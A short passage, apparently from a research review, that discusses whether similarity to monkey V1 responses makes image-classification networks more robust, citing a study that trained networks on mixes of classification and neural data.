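The correlations are evidence against using a general alignment score to choose a robust network. Testing whether alignment itself makes networks robust requires experiments that vary alignment while keeping the architecture and the labelled images the same. Safarani and colleagues came close to this by training networks on 12 mixes of classification and neural data. The networks that predicted monkey V1 responses better were also more robust.
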